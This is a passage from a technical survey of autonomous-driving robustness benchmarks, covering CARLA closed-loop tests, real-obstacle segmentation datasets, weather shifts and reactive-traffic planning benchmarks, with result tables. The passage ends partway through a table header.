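The success rate doesn't reward collisions, but it also counts a correct stop at a permanent blockage as a failure, because the car doesn't finish. Fail2Drive avoids this by removing the obstacle on its blocked roads after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still succeed.

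Even so, a system with a lower success rate can be safer. In *AutoAgent0*, adding only a rule-based check of the planned path to the SparseDriveV2 model cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. The success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car could reject a dangerous path but had no good alternative.

### Why repeated runs differ

CARLA can produce different results from the same starting conditions. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine calculated different movements. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also identifies collisions as a key source of such variation, along with the load on the computer.

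Testers who study failures are therefore looking at the runs that are hardest to reproduce. The driving score adds to the problem, because one extra collision with a vehicle multiplies the score for the whole route by 0.60. Scores vary more on long routes, where random events have more time to build up. *Bench2Drive*, an earlier CARLA benchmark, describes this high variance as a weakness of older tests. Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive in using short routes.

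Repeating each run helps but is slow. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA tends to run slower than real time. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on a single graphics processor to run their seven driving agents.

Three runs per route in Fail2Drive are enough to show that the large overall drops in success rate are real. If the 300 runs in each condition were independent, the standard error of a difference in success rate would be about 4 percentage points. SimLingo's 24-point drop would then be far too large to be due to chance, but Orion's 6-point drop might be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because runs on the same route are not fully independent.

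The results for single classes are less certain because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, an average of about six per class. A variant such as the construction site without its warning sign has even fewer. A fall from 100 to 0 is still convincing with so few pairs, but a ten-point difference between two models in one class is not.

### What CARLA results cannot establish

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. CARLA's images and physics are only roughly realistic, and how well simulated results predict real ones has to be tested separately. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, but not sufficient. Calling it necessary seems too strong. A system trained on real camera images could fail in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar, and still recognise a real hay bale.

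The causes of the failures may also be partly specific to CARLA. The 2025 study traces PlanT 2.0's errors to the narrow range of obstacles in its training data and to an expert that always drives around them in the same way. The only static obstacles in that data were parts of construction sites. A company with recordings of millions of kilometres of real driving has more varied data, so its system may not have learned the same shortcuts, although it may have learned others.

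Fail2Drive also can't measure the effect of an unfamiliar town, because both routes in a pair are in the same place. All its routes are in Town 13, which was included in PlanT 2.0's training data. In 2025, Gerstenecker and colleagues trained a version of PlanT 2.0 without that town. It scored 13.4 on CARLA's official Town 13 routes, compared with 28.6 for the version trained with the town, using a driving score adjusted for long routes.

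The average fall of 22.8% is not a failure rate for real traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose the 17 classes to expose weaknesses, and the average weights every route equally, however rare its situation is. For example, a wall with a photograph of a road on it counts as much as a badly parked car.

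## Which driving benchmarks use real obstacles, and what do their scores show?

Several benchmarks test detectors on photographs of real obstacles instead of simulated ones. They measure only how well a detector marks obstacle pixels in a fixed set of images, not whether a car brakes or steers in response.

### Where the images come from

Lost and Found, the 2016 dataset by Pinggera and colleagues, shows objects on German streets in clear weather, filmed with a camera setup like that of Cityscapes. According to Chan and colleagues, its test set has 1,203 images with 1,864 obstacles of nine types. The annotators outlined only the obstacles and the road surface, so these labels can't be used to score the rest of the street. The filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, excludes the children, the bicycles and some images with invalid labels, and has 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacles of seven types.

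These images are less varied than you might expect from their number. They come from 12 scenes, and many are neighbouring frames from the same video. Chan and colleagues show a sequence that contributes 18 frames, several of them almost identical.

Fishyscapes Lost and Found uses some of the same photographs with new labels that cover most of the street. Pixels labeled as familiar make up about 81% of these images, compared with 15% in LostAndFound-NoKnown. A detector that flags a harmless shop window therefore loses points here but not under the original labels. The dataset has 100 public images and 275 test images with hidden labels.

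RoadAnomaly, from 2019, contains web photographs of animals and other unusual things in street scenes. Chan and colleagues removed its poor images, corrected its labels and added 68 new photographs to make RoadAnomaly21, which has 100 images, each showing a different place. The only unfamiliar objects are animals in 59 images and vehicles, such as rickshaws and jet skis, in 23. Another 7 images have both, and the other 11 have things like tents. The largest object covers more than a third of its image.

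RoadObstacle21 consists of staged scenes. Chan and colleagues placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany and took 222 photographs, then added 105 from an earlier road-obstacle dataset. Images of the same scene show the obstacle at noticeably different distances. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 make up the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.

| Dataset | Images | Labelled regions | Object types | Recording conditions | Scored area |
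| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 | 7 | Germany, clear | Road |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | 100 | 165 | 7 | Germany, clear | Most of the street |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 26 | Worldwide, clear or snow | Most of the street |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 31 | Switzerland and Germany, varied roads | Road |

The 327 images of RoadObstacle21 don't seem to include night scenes, although Shoeb and colleagues say they do. Chan and colleagues divide their images by road type, and the seven groups without night or snowstorm scenes already add up to 327. Some of these images show a cracked road surrounded by snow, but the night and snowstorm scenes are in an extra set of 85 images that doesn't count towards the main scores.

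### Unknown objects or anything on the road

RoadAnomaly21 belongs to the benchmark's anomaly track, which tests whether a detector finds objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes anywhere in the image. A cow in a field counts, but a parked car doesn't because cars are one of the 19 classes. Annotators exclude regions that are neither clearly familiar nor of interest, such as mountains and street lights.

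The obstacle track, which uses RoadObstacle21, tests whether a method can detect anything blocking the road ahead. Any object surrounded by road counts as an obstacle, even if it belongs to a known class. Objects off the road, such as a cow in a field, are not scored, and an oddly coloured patch of asphalt counts as road. Chan and colleagues added this track partly because class boundaries can be vague. For example, it may be unclear whether a rickshaw is a kind of car, but a vehicle must avoid it either way.

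In practice the tracks overlap, because all the objects in RoadObstacle21 are also outside the Cityscapes classes. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a detector would find an object from a Cityscapes class, such as a motorcycle lying on the road.

### The same detectors on familiar and new roads

Shoeb and colleagues list results for many detectors on LostAndFound-NoKnown and the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. LostAndFound-NoKnown resembles Cityscapes in its camera, country and light, while the obstacle track differs considerably from Cityscapes. The table gives the AUPRC, in per cent, for the sixteen detectors that appear in both lists.

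| Detector | Outlier exposure | LostAndFound-NoKnown | Obstacle track | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RbA | Yes | 79.25 | 95.12 | +15.9 |
| UEM | Yes | 81.04 | 94.38 | +13.3 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.67 | 87.08 | +8.4 |
| LR | Yes | 83.70 | 92.00 | +8.3 |
| Maximized Entropy | Yes | 77.90 | 85.07 | +7.2 |
| PixOOD | No | 85.07 | 88.90 | +3.8 |
| DaCUP | No | 81.37 | 81.50 | +0.1 |
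| Ensemble | No | 2.89 | 1.06 | −1.8 |
| FlowEneDet | No | 79.75 | 73.71 | −6.0 |
| Maximum Softmax | No | 30.14 | 15.72 | −14.4 |
| DOoD | No | 79.50 | 64.30 | −15.2 |
| Image Resynthesis | No | 57.08 | 37.71 | −19.4 |
| MC Dropout | No | 36.78 | 4.88 | −31.9 |
| JSRNet | No | 74.17 | 28.09 | −46.1 |
| PGN | No | 69.30 | 16.52 | −52.8 |
| Embedding Density | No | 61.70 | 0.82 | −60.9 |

A good score under conditions like those of the training data doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. FlowEneDet and JSRNet differ by less than six points on LostAndFound-NoKnown but by more than 45 on the obstacle track. RbA leads on the obstacle track but ranks seventh on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where PixOOD leads.

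The way the detectors work may explain some of the large drops in score. JSRNet learns what road looks like and flags anything that looks different, so it can wrongly flag an unfamiliar road surface. Its successor, DaCUP, can represent several kinds of road appearance, and its score stayed the same. Embedding Density uses a density model of network features, and these features can be uncommon across an entire gravel road.

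RbA works differently. It builds on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and gives each one probabilities for the known classes. Let $q_k$ be the support that a pixel gets for class $k$, added up over all proposed regions. The unfamiliarity score is

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k).$$

A higher score means a less familiar pixel. A road pixel with support of about 1 for "road" and none for the other classes scores about −0.76, while a pallet pixel with almost no support for any class scores close to 0. Gravel causes no false alarm as long as the network still classifies it as road.

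All five detectors with outlier exposure improved on the obstacle track, while nine of the other eleven did worse. Training on pasted objects may have taught the five detectors to respond to objects in general and ignore odd road surfaces. But several of them also have newer or larger networks. The fairest comparison in the table is between Maximum Softmax and Maximized Entropy, because Chan and colleagues tested both with the same network design. Maximized Entropy adds further training on COCO images. Its score rose by 7 points, while Maximum Softmax's fell by 14.

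Other results count against a general rule. PEBAL also uses outlier exposure, but its AUPRC on the obstacle track was only 4.98%. Shoeb and colleagues also trained a version of Maximized Entropy on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Its score was slightly lower on the obstacle track (81.51%) than on LostAndFound-NoKnown (85.42%).

### What the comparison can't show

The changes in the table reflect different obstacles as well as new roads. RbA gained 16 points, which we would not expect from a less familiar road alone. Something about the obstacle track must make it easier for this detector, perhaps the choice of objects, their distances or the quality of the labels. The same factor may also have reduced other detectors' losses, so JSRNet might have lost even more if only the roads had changed.

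The rarity of obstacle pixels pushes the other way. In both datasets, obstacles cover about 0.12% of all pixels, but the scored familiar road covers 15.31% in LostAndFound-NoKnown and 39.08% in RoadObstacle21. Obstacles therefore make up about 0.78% of the scored pixels in the former and 0.31% in the latter. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% on both. Its precision is

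$$\frac{0.0078 \times 0.8}{0.0078 \times 0.8 + 0.9922 \times 0.005} \approx 56\%$$

on LostAndFound-NoKnown and, by the same calculation, about 33% on the obstacle track. So AUPRC can fall even if the detector separates obstacles from road equally well in both places. This can't explain a fall from 61.70 to 0.82, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

The results are clearer when obstacles found and false alarms are counted separately, and Chan and colleagues report both for their own set of detectors. In the table, an obstacle counts as found if its sIoU is above 0.25, the most lenient of their cut-offs, and false alarms are the average number of false regions per image.

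| Detector | Obstacles found, LostAndFound-NoKnown | Obstacles found, obstacle track | False regions per image, LostAndFound-NoKnown | False regions per image, obstacle track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximized Entropy | 63% | 65% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SynBoost | 55% | 66% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Road inpainting | 63% | 80% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Embedding Density | 62% | 63% | 1.8 | 33.6 |
| Maximum Softmax | 27% | 34% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
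| Mahalanobis | 55% | 24% | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Embedding Density found about the same share of obstacles on both datasets, and nearly as many as Maximized Entropy. Its AUPRC fell sharply because it produced almost 19 times as many false regions per image on the new roads. The larger road area can explain only part of that increase. So for most detectors in the table, the new roads mainly caused false alarms. Mahalanobis is the exception, since it also missed far more obstacles.

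AUPRC can be equally low for a detector that misses obstacles on gravel and one that flags the gravel itself. In a car, the first would give no warning of the obstacles, while the second would cause constant stops.

### Wet roads, night and snow

The results by road type avoid some of the problems of comparing two datasets, because the same team made the images for one benchmark. The objects and distances still vary between road types, and most groups have fewer than 50 images. These are AUPRC scores in per cent from Chan and colleagues:

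| Scene | Images | Maximized Entropy | Road inpainting | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravel | 33 | 98.6 | 88.4 | 65.8 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves, after rain | 47 | 96.9 | 77.0 | 46.7 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Bricks | 39 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 40 | 77.1 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Motorway | 30 | 64.3 | 83.1 | 61.2 |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 43.2 | 29.4 | 13.9 |
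| All 327 images | 327 | 85.1 | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| Night (extra set) | – | 41.0 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
| Snowstorm (extra set) | – | 30.5 | 55.3 | 21.2 |

Maximized Entropy has by far the best overall score of the three, but its score falls by more than half at night and in a snowstorm, where road inpainting beats it. It did only slightly better in low sun on a wet road, a common driving condition, than at night.

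Mahalanobis's overall score of 20.9 is lower than its score on six of the seven road types, which is another effect of pooling. Obstacles may stand out from the road within each type, but if the wet road gets higher unfamiliarity scores than an obstacle on bricks, no single threshold works for both roads. The same problem arises when a car drives from one road onto the other.

### Blind spots

On LostAndFound-NoKnown and the obstacle track, the evaluators know where the road is and score only that area. A car has to get the road area from another network, which may make mistakes. Shoeb and colleagues argue that knowing the road area nearly reduces the task to separating foreground from background. Unlike other detectors, JSRNet, DaCUP and LR explicitly use this. Scoring only the road also leaves out hazards beside it, such as a deer about to cross.

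Fishyscapes Lost and Found gives an idea of how much scores rise when only the road counts. Its public images come from the same source as LostAndFound-NoKnown, but it scores most of the street instead of just the road. Maximized Entropy's AUPRC was 44.3% on these images and 77.9% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. For Image Resynthesis, the figures were 5.1% and 57.1%. The scored area doesn't fully explain these gaps, because the benchmarks also differ in their image selection and labels, and obstacle pixels are rarer when most of the street counts.

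Removing predicted regions under 50 pixels on the obstacle track and under 500 on the anomaly track also improves the scores. Without this step, Maximized Entropy's false regions on the obstacle track rose from 158 to 758 at a cut-off of 0.5, and its average $F_1$ fell from 54.2% to 30.3%. It missed 177 obstacles with or without the step.

The limits may penalize a better detector more. Chan and colleagues report that the smallest labelled regions are 18 pixels on the obstacle track and 122 on the anomaly track. Both are below the limits, which would therefore remove even a perfect outline of the smallest obstacle. Participants can avoid this by submitting their own processed predictions.

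The object-level scores also depend on a threshold that the evaluators choose using the ground-truth labels. Chan and colleagues tested other thresholds on the same images and found that most detectors were already close to their best possible average $F_1$, with a largest gap of 4.1 points. This doesn't show whether a threshold set on dry asphalt would still work in the rain. Shoeb and colleagues add that some detectors have only a narrow range of useful thresholds, so a small error in setting the threshold can ruin the result, and the usual scores don't reflect this.

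The number of object types is small, from 7 to 31. Hidden labels make it harder to tune a detector to the test, but the images are public, so developers can see which kinds of objects to expect. Chan and colleagues warn that the benchmark can't certify a system for use on real roads.

The scenes are also static and rather simple. Shoeb and colleagues note that they lack obstacles that move or are partly hidden behind other objects. Movement matters because the car should respond differently to an animal that may run than to a lost crate that will stay still.

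They also consider the existing datasets saturated. The pixel scores on the obstacle track fit that view, with RbA reaching an AUPRC of 95.12% and an FPR95 of 0.08%. The object scores fit it less well, since RbA's average $F_1$ was 57.44% and the best detector by that measure, LR, reached 78.40%. LR also had the highest average $F_1$ on LostAndFound-NoKnown, at 72.60%. Detectors still had plenty of room to improve at finding whole obstacles in 2025.

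The strongest detectors also have practical drawbacks. RbA uses a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. In their experiments, outlier exposure with RbA lowered mean intersection over union on the familiar Cityscapes classes by 2.5 points. Familiar objects are far more common than lost cargo, so a carmaker might not accept that loss. UEM avoids it by leaving the segmentation network unchanged and adding a separate module for unfamiliar objects.

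### Telling one obstacle from another

The pixel labels in these datasets mark a flock of overlapping sheep as one region, but a planner may need to account for thirty animals that can each move separately. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels every unfamiliar object individually in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Its test set has 787 images, including 412 from RoadObstacle21, which matches the total of that dataset's 327 main images and 85 extra night and snowstorm images.

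With the new labels, the number of unfamiliar objects rose from 262 to 739 in RoadAnomaly21 and from 388 to 557 in RoadObstacle21, though part of the RoadObstacle21 increase probably comes from the extra images.

The main score is average precision (AP) over objects. A predicted object counts as correct if its overlap with the true object exceeds a threshold. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. To score well, a detector must therefore outline objects accurately as well as identify them correctly. The table gives AP in per cent for three methods, with separate results by object size.

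| Method | All objects | Under 1,000 pixels | 1,000–10,000 pixels | Over 10,000 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UGainS | 25.19 | 8.50 | 34.43 | 17.41 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.73 | 1.32 | 30.29 | 32.19 |
| U3HS | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

UGainS is the best of the three. It starts with an unfamiliarity map from RbA, picks points in the unfamiliar areas and passes them to the Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines the object at a given point. Mask2Anomaly groups connected unfamiliar pixels into objects, which works better for large objects but sometimes merges neighbouring ones.

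UGainS's score rises to 42.81 when only the 50% limit is used, so imprecise outlines explain part of the low result. The score for small objects is the most worrying, because obstacles that look small in the image are often far away, and detecting them then gives the car the most time to react.

Nekrasov and colleagues also scored bounding boxes around the objects, and UGainS reached an AP of 11.14. It produced about 12 boxes per image and found about 41% of the objects, averaged over the overlap thresholds. They report that later work got clearly better results from Grounding DINO and similar text-guided detectors but still left much room for improvement.

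### Rare objects in ordinary traffic

CODA, the set of scenes mined from driving logs, has the natural traffic that staged datasets lack. Its three parts contain 1,500 images with 5,937 boxed objects, many more than OoDIS has. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, CODA classes about 90% of these objects as novel.

CODA's objects are closer to the known classes than those in OoDIS, and drivers meet them more often. CODA is therefore better for testing how a detector handles everyday surprises, but it is a weaker test of truly strange objects. To be scored on CODA, a detector that marks pixels must first convert its output into boxes, and the resulting score isn't comparable with AUPRC on the obstacle track. CODA's labels are also public, so developers can tune their detectors to them.

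### Lidar and video

A camera can fail to record an obstacle clearly. Chan and colleagues tested their detectors on an Indian dataset of small obstacles with deliberately difficult camera images, many of them dark or blurred. The best detector, SynBoost, missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles even at the most lenient cut-off. The detectors didn't use the dataset's lidar measurements.

*Spotting the Unexpected* (STU), a 2025 dataset, moves the task to lidar. It labels unfamiliar objects in the 3D points from driving sequences and includes the matching camera images. Lidar works without daylight and measures an object's shape directly, but a small, distant object may reflect only a few laser pulses.

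Video benchmarks can also test whether a detector keeps flagging an obstacle from frame to frame. Karthik and Georgescu argue in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* that detectors which process each frame separately give inconsistent results between frames. If a crate triggers an alarm in one frame but not the next, the planner has to decide whether to brake for it. Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences, one of the video datasets with real obstacles, tests whether a system can follow each obstacle over time. It has 938 labelled frames from 44 videos.

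An alarm can also come too late. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos*, the simulated dataset of 120,000 frames, takes this delay into account in its scoring. The benchmarks of single photographs don't, although Chan and colleagues measured how long each detector needed per image on one graphics card. At 50 km/h a car covers about 13.9 metres per second, which gives these distances:

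| Detector | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximized Entropy | 1.07 s | 15 m |
| SynBoost | 2.09 s | 29 m |
| Embedding Density | 10.66 s | 148 m |
| Mahalanobis | 63.60 s | 883 m |

These times come from research code on older hardware, and a carmaker could surely reduce them. Maximum Softmax took 1.17 seconds and needs almost no computation beyond the segmentation network, so most of Maximized Entropy's time was probably spent running the network itself. Still, the obstacle track does not score speed, so a detector that needs a minute per image gets full credit for detecting a crate even though the car would have hit it well before the detector finished.

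## Which driving tests change the weather, the place or the traffic?

A parked van can become dangerous without any change to the van. A car that travels at speed $v$ and first detects the van at distance $D$ can stop in time only if

$$D > v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $t$ is the delay before the brakes act, $\mu$ is the grip between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In an invented example, the car drives at 50 km/h and starts braking after half a second. It needs about 21 m on a dry road ($\mu = 0.7$) and 31.5 m on a wet one ($\mu = 0.4$).

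| Conditions | Car detects van at | Distance needed | Stops in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, dry road | 60 m | 21 m | Yes |
| Clear, wet road | 60 m | 31.5 m | Yes |
| Fog, dry road | 25 m | 21 m | Yes |
| Fog, wet road | 25 m | 31.5 m | No |

In this example, fog and a wet road cause a crash only when they occur together. A new place can have a higher speed limit or a bend that hides the van in the car's path, and traffic in the next lane can stop the car from steering around it. Most benchmarks change only some of these conditions.

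### Weather and damaged cameras

The AST 2026 benchmark, from a software-testing conference in April 2026, tests nine OOD detectors on driving images. The detectors fall into four families, based on distance, density, reconstruction and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images like those in the training data. A program makes the unfamiliar images by applying three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which alter pixels to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors gave the best and steadiest results, closely followed by density-based ones. Results from the other two families varied more.

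On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, by contrast, the Mahalanobis and Embedding Density detectors did badly, partly because they flagged unfamiliar road surfaces. The two results are compatible because rain changes the features of the whole image, and these detectors respond to that change. This response is correct when the task is to notice rain, but it is a false alarm when the task is to find a crate on a wet road.

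Some of the AST benchmark's original images are real photographs, but all of its bad weather is artificial. Real rain also makes puddles that reflect headlights and changes how people drive and walk, but a filter adds neither effect.

In *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, Huber (2024, Johannes Kepler University Linz) tested leading detectors under sensor damage, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in all of them. Even changing single pixels to imitate an ageing image sensor could noticeably alter their performance. A good detector should ignore a dead pixel, because it makes almost no difference to driving.

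A car may not need an OOD detector to identify a dirty lens. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) lists hardware diagnostics and comparisons between sensors among the traditional methods. Image-quality software can also help, but usually produces a single score, which doesn't show the type of damage, its location in the image or the risk to perception.

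### Real weather in the BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with six test sets. One has real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Another reuses SegmentMeIfYouCan images. The other four use Cityscapes images to which software adds raindrops on the lens, light flares, unfamiliar objects or random backgrounds for the road and sidewalk.

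The challenge has two main scores. The semantic score measures how well a network labels familiar things under the changed conditions, and whether its confidence is lower where its labels are wrong. The OOD score measures whether its confidence is low on unfamiliar objects. The challenge ranks networks by the harmonic mean of the two scores, called the BRAVO index. The table shows some of the networks trained only on Cityscapes labels, though several started from a network pre-trained on other images.

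| Network | Semantic score | OOD score | BRAVO index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 (large) with linear decoder | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 (giant) with Mask2Former decoder | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| PhyFea | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| RbA (baseline) | 27.7 | 59.3 | 37.7 |

Across all submissions, the two scores were uncorrelated ($R = -0.05$). PhyFea performed nearly as well as the winner under the changed conditions but detected unfamiliar objects poorly. The Mask2Former version of DINOv2 detected them best, but its average overlap with the correct labels on familiar things was 49.1%, compared with 76.7% for the winner. The accompanying text nevertheless describes the Mask2Former version as the more accurate one.

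Even the winner's confidence scores did not reliably identify its mistakes. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly labelled pixels also accepted 38.2% of the wrongly labelled ones.

Vu and colleagues also let teams train on up to seven datasets, including images from India and the United States. The best index in that track was only 62.6. The teams and networks differed between tracks, so the scores don't isolate the effect of more varied data. PixOOD entered both tracks. Its index barely changed (61.2 and 60.8), but its OOD score rose from 64.0 to 72.7 while its semantic score fell from 58.7 to 52.3.

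The OOD score uses only the SegmentMeIfYouCan images and the images with added objects, so the challenge tests real fog and unfamiliar objects separately. A network with a high index could still miss a crate in fog.

### A new city

*Shifts* (2021) includes a vehicle-motion dataset that changes both the city and the weather. Each scene lasts ten seconds, and a model uses the first five to predict where vehicles will go in the last five. Self-driving cars with cameras, radar and lidar collected the data over eight months, and their perception software turned it into tracks of the surrounding traffic.

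The in-domain test scenes match the training data in both location and type of precipitation. The shifted scenes differ in at least one of the two, so a dry road in a new city and a snowy road in a familiar one both count as shifted. If a model does worse on the shifted scenes as a whole, the cause could be the snow, the streets or the local driving style. A tester has to separate the scenes by city and weather to narrow down the cause.

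The model also works from tracks, so snow affects it only through how people drive and through tracking errors. Such a test can't show whether a camera network would recognise a snow-covered car.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses the dataset and reports 388,406 training and 36,804 test sequences from Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Ann Arbor, Modiin and Tel Aviv. It measures how well a detector can tell shifted scenes from familiar ones, using the area under the ROC curve.

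The score measures whether a detector detects the population shift, not whether it detects wrong predictions. If Ann Arbor counts as shifted, a detector scores higher for flagging a car driving straight along an empty road there, even though that car may be as easy to predict as one doing the same in Moscow.

*Forecasting the Past* also tests unusual motion, which Shifts does not isolate, by creating it artificially in another dataset, Argoverse 1. This separates changed behaviour from changed weather and place, but the behaviour is invented. Both tests concern predicting how other vehicles move, so testing the driving itself requires a different kind of benchmark.

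### Other drivers and rare events

Many planning benchmarks fill the road with cars that all follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping to a lane and a safe distance from the car ahead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that such traffic is too predictable. PDM, a rule-based planner, compares 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. Although it can't change lanes, it scores 92.13 out of 100 on a popular benchmark called Val14. On interPlan, a set of difficult scenes written by hand, it scores 41.68.

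Their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts from real recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They give each scene an interactivity score,

$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right),$$

where each $c_i$ measures one kind of difficulty, $\tau_i$ is the value beyond which it earns no more points, and $w_i$ is its weight. The measures include how many recorded paths cross the car's own, how often a collision was less than three seconds away, how much the recorded driver braked and steered, and how many road users were within 40 m. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if the route requires a turn or lane change and 0.5 otherwise. The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes make up Interactive1k. Another 1,000, chosen at random, make up Random1k.

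A planner then drives one car in each scene among eight kinds of traffic. These include IDM cars, cautious and aggressive cars, cars that replay the recording, and cars controlled by a network trained through self-play, in which one network learns by driving all the cars in a scene. A planner gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane position. These are some of the mean scores out of 100:

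| Planner | Interactive1k, self-play traffic | Interactive1k, IDM traffic | Interactive1k, replayed traffic | Random1k, IDM traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 63.7 |
| Self-play network | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| SMART, trained to imitate recorded drivers | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 | 47.7 |
| PDM with self-play network | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 65.8 |

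PDM beats the self-play network in random scenes, but the network does about twice as well as PDM in interactive ones. A benchmark with only ordinary traffic would have ranked PDM higher and would not have shown its weakness in interactive scenes.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play network has overfitted to cars that drive as it does. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the network's score falls by 35% between self-play and replayed traffic, while the scores of PDM and IDM, which did not train with self-play cars, fall by 29% and 41%. The collision rates are more convincing, because the network almost never causes a collision with self-play cars, but its rate with IDM cars is about ten times higher and does not fall steadily with more training. Some of this difference may be because self-play cars are better at getting out of the way.

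BehaviorBench gives planners the positions of nearby road users directly, so neither weather nor unusual appearance can affect the results. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements, and the benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. The selection rule favours crowded scenes with crossing paths. A scene where the recorded driver stopped and waited would probably score low, even if driving on would have been dangerous.

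Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, selects scenes by rarity instead. Its dataset for planners that work directly from camera images, *WOD-E2E* (2025), covers situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. It has 4,021 segments of about 11 seconds each, about 12 hours in total.

Earlier open-loop tests compare a planned path with what the recorded driver did. But in an unusual situation, braking and steering around a hazard may both be acceptable, and the recording contains only one of them. Waymo therefore uses a Rater Feedback Score, which accounts for people's preferences between possible paths. The test is still open-loop, so it can show only that a plan looks reasonable at one moment.

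### Replayed, reactive and reconstructed traffic

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded traffic in a closed-loop test. The team took 800 scenarios from 100 hours of roadside video at 15 intersections in Beijing and rebuilt the intersections in CARLA. The tested model drives one car, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, a method called log replay.

Log replay preserves what people did, including awkward movements that a traffic model might never produce. But the other road users can't react, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it. The further the tested car departs from the original drive, the less realistic the traffic becomes. Yu and colleagues accept this drawback because existing reactive models can behave erratically at busy intersections.

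Reactive traffic, as in most of BehaviorBench, can test whether a planner merges or gives way sensibly. But the results depend on the model that controls the other cars, so Distelzweig and colleagues use several models.

Yu and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results for the same models:

| Model | Average distance from recorded path | Success rate | Driving score | Success at red lights |
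| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% | 62.3 | 22.7% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% | 61.0 | 18.2% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% | 77.6 | 100% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% | 48.5 | 22.7% |
| AD-MLP (no camera input) | 8.36 m | 1.0% | 29.0 | 4.5% |

Distance from the recorded paths identifies the two worst models but not the best one. VAD stays closest, yet UniAD drives better and is much more reliable at red lights. The red-light group is small, though, since VAD's 22.7% success rate would match 5 successes in 22 scenarios.

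The roadside cameras also recorded traffic that the tested car couldn't see. When Yu and colleagues removed every road user hidden from the car's own cameras, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, although TCP's fell slightly. Tests built from a single car's recordings may therefore be somewhat too easy, since they leave out hidden road users, such as a cyclist behind a truck. DriveE2E covers six kinds of weather and all times of day, but it is a weak test of new places. It has only 15 intersections, so most test scenarios probably come from intersections that were also used in training.

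Reconstructed scenes keep the look of a real recording but let a tester change what happens. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns recorded drives into 3D scenes from which a program can render new camera views. The program then moves an ordinary car from the scene onto a path timed so that the original drive would end in a crash, and calculates a swerve or braking manoeuvre that avoids it.

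Two planners were trained further on 100 of these scenarios, then tested with 2,000 runs each in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark of reconstructed scenes. The first two columns of results show the distance between the planned path and the calculated safe one, three seconds ahead, in 20 CriticalScenes scenarios kept out of training.

| Planner | Distance before | Distance after | Closed-loop collisions before | Closed-loop collisions after |
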